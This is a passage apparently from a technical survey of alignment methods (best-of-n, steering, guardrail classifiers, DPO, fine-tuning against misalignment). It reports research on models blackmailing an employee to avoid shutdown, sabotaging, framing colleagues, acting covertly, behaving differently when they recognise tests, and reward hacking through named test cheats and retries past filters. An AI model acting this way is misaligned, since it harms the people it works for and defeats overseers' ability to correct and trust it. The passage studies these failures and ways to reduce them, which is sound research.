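∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues showed that the true divergence can be much smaller, though many earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. For instance, with only two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

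A small divergence suggests that the model keeps most of its abilities, but whether the chosen responses are good depends on the scorer. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful. If the scorer ranks all of them below the harmless ones, best-of-4 returns a harmful response only when all four draws are harmful, or once in 10,000 tries. If the scorer ranks them above the harmless ones, best-of-4 returns a harmful response about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and both results satisfy the bounds.

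Real scorers judge most responses accurately but a few very badly, and best-of-n tends to select those few. A scorer's output is the response's true quality plus an error, so the highest score among many often goes to a response with a large error in its favour. If one response in 500 is bad but outscores every good one, best-of-16 returns such a response about 3% of the time and best-of-512 about 64%. The n-fold cap doesn't limit the second figure, since 512 × 1/500 is more than 1.

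Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed this in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% as the number of responses, n, grew, and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Their remedy lowers the score of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's activations on typical responses. When its prediction is far off, the response is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the error. This raised accuracy at n = 512 to 81.1% on GSM8K, but only to 11.0% on the harder problems. Choosing the least unusual response without the reward model reached 22.1% there, so the reward model's scores made selection worse on those problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking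 in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a gentler option, soft best-of-n, which lets a developer choose a point between ordinary sampling and always taking the top-scoring response.

Guided decoding makes the choice at every token, instead of waiting for complete responses. Alignment-Aware Decoding, which Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, introduced, uses two versions of a model, one from before direct preference optimization and one from after it. In theory, a response's probability after preference training is its earlier probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A habit from the earlier model can therefore survive even if people dislike it. Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels the habit and leaves the effect of the reward:

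A(v) = log [p_after(v) / p_before(v)]

The method picks the token v with the highest A(v). To avoid nonsense, it considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the preference-trained model.

Suppose preference training lowers the probability of "anywhere" as the next word from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises the probability of "between" from 0.10 to 0.30. Ordinary greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word, still picks "anywhere", but Alignment-Aware Decoding picks "between" because its probability tripled.

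An AI judge preferred the method's responses to those of ordinary decoding 76% of the time when both came from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. When 40 people compared responses from a model of the same size and training, they preferred the method's 58.7% of the time. The improvement looks real, but the AI judge probably exaggerated it. The method runs two models for every token, which doubles the computation, and it needs both versions of a model, which few developers publish. Results were mixed for models trained with reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, a serious limitation because developers use reinforcement learning so widely.

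### Steering activations

Steering changes a model's activations. To build a steering vector, a developer collects the model's activations at one layer on responses that show a trait, such as flattery, and on responses that don't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

During use, the developer adds a multiple of v to each activation h at that layer:

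h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the method works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the first number tracks flattery and the second tracks the level of detail. Two flattering responses have activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), which average (5, 2). Two plain responses have activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average (2, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector v = (3, 2).

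Suppose the model starts another flattering answer, with activation (5, 3). Setting α = −1 moves the activation to (2, 1). This reduces flattery to the level of the plain responses, but it also makes the answer less detailed, because the flattering examples happened to be more detailed and the vector includes that difference. Setting α = −3 moves the activation to (−4, −3), far from every example. The later layers were not trained on inputs like that, so the text may become incoherent.

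Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated recipe that Chen and colleagues introduced with them in 2025. For each trait, the recipe uses five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, for 200 responses in total, and the vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer needs only a description of the trait in words to start, and can use the vector to monitor the trait as well as to change it.

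In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose vectors could reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They asked models philosophical questions after stating the user's opinion. Without a vector, Google's Gemma 2 27B chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time. A vector built specifically to reduce sycophancy from about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers lowered this rate by 8.9 percentage points, and a ready-made vector for the role of "Skeptic" lowered it by 9.6.

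With two possible answers, a rate near 50% could mean either that the model has stopped deferring to the user or that steering has damaged it so much that it is guessing. Random vectors of the same length had little effect on Gemma, which suggests that the direction mattered. On Qwen 3 32B, random vectors also reduced sycophancy noticeably, so some of the benefit there may have come from disturbing the model in any direction. Qwen still got all 16 factual questions right when Kelkar and colleagues steered it towards "Skeptic" or "Judge", but they did not test its general abilities more widely. When they steered it too hard towards "Pacifist", it repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over.

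Standard capability tests can miss this kind of damage. Izawa and colleagues steered two models with 7 and 8 billion weights towards and away from six personas, and tested them on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. For five of the six personas, scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the models' written answers had stopped making sense. The answers stopped making sense sooner when extreme traits were strengthened than when they were suppressed, which is good for safety uses. In the same study, steering just three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, changed the persona with less damage than steering the whole layer.

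Side effects on other behaviours are common too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affected others, using 67 behaviours and three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They found a significant effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Much of the pattern came from a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, similar to the one in the two-dimensional example.

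In these tests, checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions was a poor way to predict side effects, explaining at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that two behaviours often affect each other differently. One model disclosed uncertainty more when steered towards thoroughness, but became less thorough when steered towards disclosing uncertainty. A vector that looked unrelated to refusal could still weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors with harmless purposes, such as producing neatly formatted data, also made it substantially easier for attackers to get around a model's safety training.

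Ong and colleagues found a better way to predict side effects. They learned how activations pass from one layer to the next in the unsteered model, and used this to correctly predict whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. Measuring all the side effects directly took about 128,000 responses per model. Building one steering vector takes a few hundred, so most of the work in using steering responsibly is checking for side effects.

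### Guardrail classifiers

Guardrail classifiers, such as the ones on Fable 5, read the user's request, the model's response or both, and estimate the chance of harm. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system blocks the response, sends the request to another model or alerts a person. Llama Guard and WildGuard are language models fine-tuned for this job. A company can add a guardrail classifier to a model it can access only through an API, and can update the classifier without changing the model.

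Raising a classifier's threshold for blocking requests reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will stop 950 harmful requests and miss 50. It will also block 9,990 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless.

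Detection rates also depend on how hard the behaviour is to recognise. Zhong and colleagues used language models to check programming agents' work for cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on tasks with many files. Agents have more places to hide a shortcut in harder work, which is also the work people most want to delegate.

A classifier doesn't change the model behind it, as the case of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. A perfect classifier could block every false report that a task is finished, but the model would still produce them, and anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without the classifier.

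Filters are also weak against repeated attempts. If a filter misses 10% of bad outputs at random, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An agent that keeps trying after each block may therefore get past the filter without intending to. Developers can reduce this risk by ending the task after the first block. A classifier is a smaller and simpler target for mathematical proof than the model it guards, though there are also proofs of what filtering cannot do.

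In April 2026, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, tried using a classifier to improve responses instead of blocking them. Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method generates a response and sends it to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores it for 13 kinds of harm. If the highest score is 0.1 or more, the method adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates a new response for each and records how the score changes. It then estimates which direction lowers the score:

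g = average of {[score(X + μU) − score(X)] / μ} × U

Here X stands for the embeddings, U for a random change and μ for its size. The method moves X a short distance against g and repeats this until the score is low enough. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

On 2,000 harmful prompts designed to get around safety training, the moderation service flagged 218 responses from Llama 3.1 8B without the method and none with it. Fixing a response took about 12 seconds on average, which is tolerable for some uses but slow for a chatbot. A steering method that Saglam and Kalogerias tested for comparison cut the number of flagged responses from 218 to 85. But on 400 plainly worded harmful requests, it raised the number from 17 to 22.

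The zero is limited evidence, because the same moderation service guided the search and judged the result. The search continued until the service gave a low score or ten rounds had passed, so low scores are partly a product of the design. As with best-of-n, the search may have found responses that score well without being good. A second classifier or human readers would be a much better test.

The method also worked less well on Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the five models, where flagged responses fell from 278 to 59. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that this model's safety training may have been too limited for any nearby embedding to produce a harmless answer. In their view, the method amplifies a model's existing safety training but cannot fully replace it.

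## Short fine-tuning runs on a finished model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects stay with the model wherever it is used, unlike those of a system prompt or a classifier. A fine-tuning run needs a dataset, computing time and a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the dataset matters much more than the loss function.

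### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning works one token at a time. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how improbable the next token was, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 to the three tokens of an answer, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the token with probability 0.2 has the most influence.

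Developers often save memory and time with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer has a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The developer can store these two grids in a separate file and remove them later.

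The loss contains no information about why an answer is good, so if every refusal in the dataset comes from a chat about weapons, the model may learn to refuse only requests about weapons, much as the file assistant learned to delete old files.

Simple supervised fine-tuning may account for much of a model's safety behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared two production Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. These versions scored about the same as the production models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at programming. The researchers cautioned that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

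### Direct preference optimization

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train a model on such comparisons. The method aims at the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

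They started from the older method's goal, which is to find the model π that maximizes

average reward r(x, y) − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. D is the KL divergence between the two models, and β is the price of moving away from the reference. Mathematicians already knew the solution to this problem, which Alignment-Aware Decoding also relies on:

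π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But the equation also works backwards and gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices, assumes that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

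L = −log σ(β × {log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]})

The first log-ratio measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference measures how far the model has moved towards the person's choice. The strength β scales this difference, σ turns it into a probability, and −log gives a large penalty when that probability is low.

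If β = 0.1 and a pair of answers has log-ratios of +2 (preferred) and −1 (rejected), the preferred answer is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by β gives 0.3. The probability of the preferred answer winning is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55.

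At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss on this pair has therefore fallen by only a fifth, and training will keep pushing the answers apart. With β = 1 the same log-ratios would give a probability of 0.953 and a loss of 0.05, and training would almost stop pushing them apart. A small β lets the model move further from the reference.

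DPO also makes a larger update when the model is more wrong about a pair, because it multiplies each update by the probability, under the model's implied rewards, that the rejected answer wins. In the example, this probability is 0.426. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. With the weighting, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, in models with up to 6 billion weights.

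The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Log-ratios of −1 and −4, for example, give the same loss as +2 and −1. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody compared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPO also depends on the quality and coverage of its fixed set of comparisons, and may inherit their biases.

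### Successors to DPO

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) compares several of the best known.

| Method | Main difference from DPO |
|---|---|
| IPO | Uses a squared loss with a target margin, to reduce overfitting |
| KTO | Learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs |
| SimPO | Drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token |
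| ORPO | Combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage |

Researchers usually test new methods on different models and data, which makes the results hard to compare. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on school mathematics using DPO and 19 variants, with five runs of each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, which could be a real gain that five runs were too few to confirm. SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO.

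The order changed at 7 billion weights, where SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning with 76.4%. A team that chose its method by testing on a small model would have rejected SimPO. The choice of method also mattered little outside the training task, as five methods that differed by 19.3 points on school mathematics differed by only 0.54 points on harder problems.

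Li tested mathematical accuracy, so a variant could still have an advantage in safety training. The study is still good evidence about speed, because its roughly 240 runs took about 235 hours of computing on a single advanced chip, or about an hour each. Runs on the largest models take far more computing, but a small team can try many ideas on small models.

Fine-tuning methods that produce similar scores can change a model's activations in different ways. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Five of the methods left each model within 0.3 points of its original score on MT-Bench, while the sixth, ORPO, cut one model's score from 6.33 to 2.12. Among the other five, DPO made it harder for a simple classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers by their activations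 in two of the three models, while KTO made it easier. A developer who relies on activations to monitor a model should therefore test the monitor again after each fine-tuning run.

### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of fine-tuning against a serious alignment failure. In 2025 it reported that models from many developers sometimes took harmful actions in honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, a model handling email for a fictional organisation reads that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

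*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged across three honeypots that tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first looked for the cause of the behaviour. Nearly all of the model's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents. They think that, with so little safety training on tool use, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction might. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

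They first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests. They had Claude generate the scenarios, collected the model's responses and used another model to filter out any that showed the misbehaviour. Training on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts, about 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* suggests a possible reason. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and varied which model had written the answers. In a similar test, the fine-tuned model resorted to blackmail when the answers came from a larger Gemini model, but not when they came from the models that supplied Olmo 3's training data. Removing the roughly 540 role-play prompts had almost no effect on blackmail, but keeping them and substituting the other models' answers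 stopped it. Deleting bad examples seems to leave a gap that related habits in the remaining data can fill. Anthropic's filtered transcripts also came from a model that sometimes misbehaved, so they may have carried over some of its habits even though they all ended well.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success when they changed the answers. They generated responses with a system prompt that described an AI as deeply opposed to deception, open about its uncertainty and willing to leave final decisions to humans. The model had usually declined the bait without this prompt, but with it the model also explained its ethical obligations. Training on these answers with the prompt removed reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and increasing the dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

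The most efficient dataset, called the difficult advice dataset, contained no honeypots. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more than 10% of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. The model declines to pick a number. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, suggests automating only easily reversible measures, and points out ways to speed up human approval.

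| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset performed as well as the best honeypot dataset with one twenty-eighth of the text, and it did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Because the advice conversations look nothing like the honeypots, it is harder to explain the result by saying the model memorized the right responses to familiar scenes.

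To create the dataset, Claude broke the constitution into topics and invented a scenario for each. It drafted the user's message, revised it and wrote an answer. It then reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow that part more closely. Skipping the revision of the user's message raised misbehaviour only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

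This result is useful for a team with little time because the rewrite needs no new algorithm or human writers. The dataset also has less than a millionth as many tokens as Olmo 3's main pretraining phase. Most of the work is in designing and comparing datasets. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments with supervised fine-tuning because it let them try variants faster than reinforcement learning did.

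It's less clear that the reasons themselves caused the gains, since the final rewrite could have improved the answers in several ways at once. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a much simpler habit. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers on those subjects. When each training answer began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

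However, a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers could not explain why. Stating the rule clearly helped, but part of the gain came from something else. The same could be true of ethical reasoning in larger models.

### From experiments to released models

A model trained on scenarios close to a test can do well on that test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

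Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the two released models that Anthropic trained on similar scenarios, so their scores mean little.

Perfect scores for later models are better evidence, but the scenarios have been public since 2025. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on two of them and found no harmful actions in a small number of runs. It concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) introduced new scenarios, and recent models, including Claude, still misbehaved in some of them.

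The experiments on Sonnet 4 don't have this problem, because Anthropic had finished pretraining the model before it published the scenarios. But they come from one company, which trained its own models on text that those models wrote and judged the results largely with its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that other developers' models may respond differently, and that a score of 0% does not rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests leave out. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

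### Teaching with documents and stories

Anthropic's researchers suspected that the blackmail came partly from what the model had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, so they tried to change those expectations more directly. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a base model on artificial documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts and articles about its constitution, and stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers then gave the models a small amount of general chat training.

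Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, in models with little chat training, so they can't be compared with the 22% for Sonnet 4. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations in which an AI set boundaries or dealt calmly with criticism, and none were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories' focus on mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

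Documents taught the constitution better than question-and-answer chats with the same content. The researchers think this is because a model gets most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, and because a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts might teach the model that assistants make things up. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Opus 4.5 did too, which suggests that models can learn a description of Claude's character without fully adopting it.

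The documents take more time than the advice dataset because the collection grew to more than 300 million tokens, about 100 times as many. The developer also has to train the base model on them and then repeat post-training, which took about nine days for Olmo 3.

OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes how the company trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios taken from research on alignment pretraining. One version was trained on scenarios in which AIs behaved well, another on scenarios in which they behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then received reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

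On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the documents about good AIs and those about bad AIs mostly led to similar scores, although the ones about good AIs did reduce blackmail. On tests with agents, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

Two differences might explain why this result differs from Anthropic's. Anthropic's documents used many formats and described the character the model would later play, while OpenAI's described other AIs in staged situations. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. If documents mainly help a model interpret its later safety training, they would do little without it.

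Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this second explanation in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about a different model spec (a developer's written description of how its model should behave). They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's spec explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the second's by a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Since the fine-tuning conversations were the same, the difference came from the reasons given in the earlier documents.

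The method also worked on agentic misalignment tests. With documents followed by fine-tuning, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model with 32 billion weights, and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone lowered the rates as far. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations with written reasoning, left them at 48% and 14%. With enough of that fine-tuning data, however, the second model reached nearly zero without any documents. The documents' main benefit there may be to reduce the data needed, since Li and colleagues reached the same result with 10 to 60 times fewer examples when they used them.

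### Whether the effects last

Developers usually keep training a model after an alignment run, so Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains would survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three were also trained on the constitution documents. Two of those three were then trained on high-quality conversations about harmlessness or about the model's own values. All four went through the same reinforcement learning, and the versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned.

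That is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning used tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Training for coding or mathematics could have a different effect. In OpenAI's experiment, the effects of the documents tended to disappear during reasoning training.

Kutasov and colleagues also found an easy way to make the reinforcement learning itself more useful. Their existing tasks were mostly harmful requests in a simple chat. They added more varied system prompts and tool descriptions but left the requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet its scores on the honeypot tests improved somewhat faster, possibly because it no longer learned to link safe behaviour with simple chats. An engineer could make this change quickly because it needs no new requests.

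Later training can undo alignment even when the new data is harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two Qwen models released by Li and colleagues, using ordinary questions and answers the model itself had generated. At the worst point, the model with only alignment fine-tuning had lost 88% of its improvement, while the one also trained on the documents had lost 39%. If alignment training had cut misbehaviour from 50% to 10%, these losses would raise it to about 45% and 26%, respectively. They ran the test once per model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

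The same study found that alignment training on answers written by Claude lowered the Qwen model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Mixing in ordinary answers from Qwen itself restored most of the score and kept misbehaviour low, but ordinary answers from Claude did not restore the score. When de la Fuente and Conmy added Qwen's answers only after the alignment training, the score recovered but the good behaviour faded. A developer can avoid some of this loss of capability by mixing the data from the start, but only if it measures capability as well as alignment.

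### OpenAI's training against covert behaviour

Researchers at OpenAI have reported large gains from training that also gives a model principles to reason about. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research that measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, it might claim to have finished work it had not done.

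The researchers used deliberative alignment, which includes supervised fine-tuning and trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. The principles prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report violations. If the model was unsure whether something violated the principles, it had to assume that it did. If it could not follow them, it had to refuse and tell a human.

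Different researchers built the tests independently of the training tasks, so the models could not simply repeat what they had practised. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. A few serious failures remained.

The gain was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results are not directly comparable, and the company did not fully understand the difference.

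A later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), looked for broader effects. It supplemented ordinary reinforcement learning with a small share of conversations about traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than one trained with the same amount of computing but without those conversations. Training on good behaviour in health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating elsewhere.

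The model also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a comparison model did. But the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

In the study with Apollo Research, the thirtyfold figure may partly reflect the models' ability to recognise tests. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. The models became more aware of evaluations after the training, so some of the improvement could disappear in real use. Ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities also increased this awareness, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by leaving out the training against covert actions.

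## Changing the text and prompts a model is trained on

A developer can also change the text or prompts used in a training stage. The change may be a single sentence, but it takes effect only when that stage runs, so a developer who thinks of it afterwards has to run the stage again. The stage can be pretraining, post-training or midtraining, which comes between the two and continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents.

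Much of this work responds to the discovery that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change a model's behaviour almost everywhere.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to answer ordinary questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or recommending crimes. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

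Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The insecure code was identical with and without the request, so the harm must have come from what the conversation implied about the assistant. Secretly adding a flaw to a user's program is malicious, but providing one for a lesson is helpful. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that models generalise from the apparent intent behind the training answers.

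Training data can cause emergent misalignment without looking harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Filtering out harmful answers could miss such data. Stopping training early is not a reliable fix either. When Betley and colleagues followed a Qwen model through training, they found no convenient point at which it had learned the task but not the misalignment.

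### Reward hacking in production training

Few developers would deliberately train an assistant on sabotaged code, but developers could cause the same problem by accident through reward hacking. This is a form of specification gaming in which a model scores well by cheating, for instance by exploiting a weak programming test.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks, in reinforcement learning environments from the company's production training, also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's environments and weights are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

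The model first needs information about the cheats, which the experiment supplies in one of two ways. In one version, the system prompt describes them and includes a request not to use them. In the other, the model trains on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, blog posts and research papers that describe them. In both versions, the model then trains by reinforcement learning on programming problems where three cheats work. One cheat ends the program with a success code before the tests can fail, and another returns an object that the computer treats as equal to any expected answer.

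Finally, the researchers run six misalignment tests. In one, the model can disrupt a system that monitors it, and in another it can frame a colleague. The malign generalisation score is the average rate of misbehaviour across the six tests.

| Model | Source of knowledge about cheats | Framed a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 39% | 10.0% |
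| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 15% | 5.7% |
| Olmo 32B | System prompt | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | System prompt | 4% | 4.1% |

The two rows for system prompts show the most misaligned of the system-prompt runs. Cheating was easy to produce, but misalignment was inconsistent, and in the Olmo models it appeared mostly in the test about framing a colleague. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from the documents alone. The highest score is also somewhat doubtful, because a comparison version of Olmo 7B, trained in the same way but with the cheats disabled, also became slightly more misaligned.

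In two of the four models, the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning, so some of the harm may come from training on text about cheating. Anthropic had not seen this early rise in its own model. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, and its score rose by only about four points. Open models may be less prone to emergent misalignment than the larger commercial ones, in which case the results in the table would understate the risk for a leading developer.

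### Inoculation prompting

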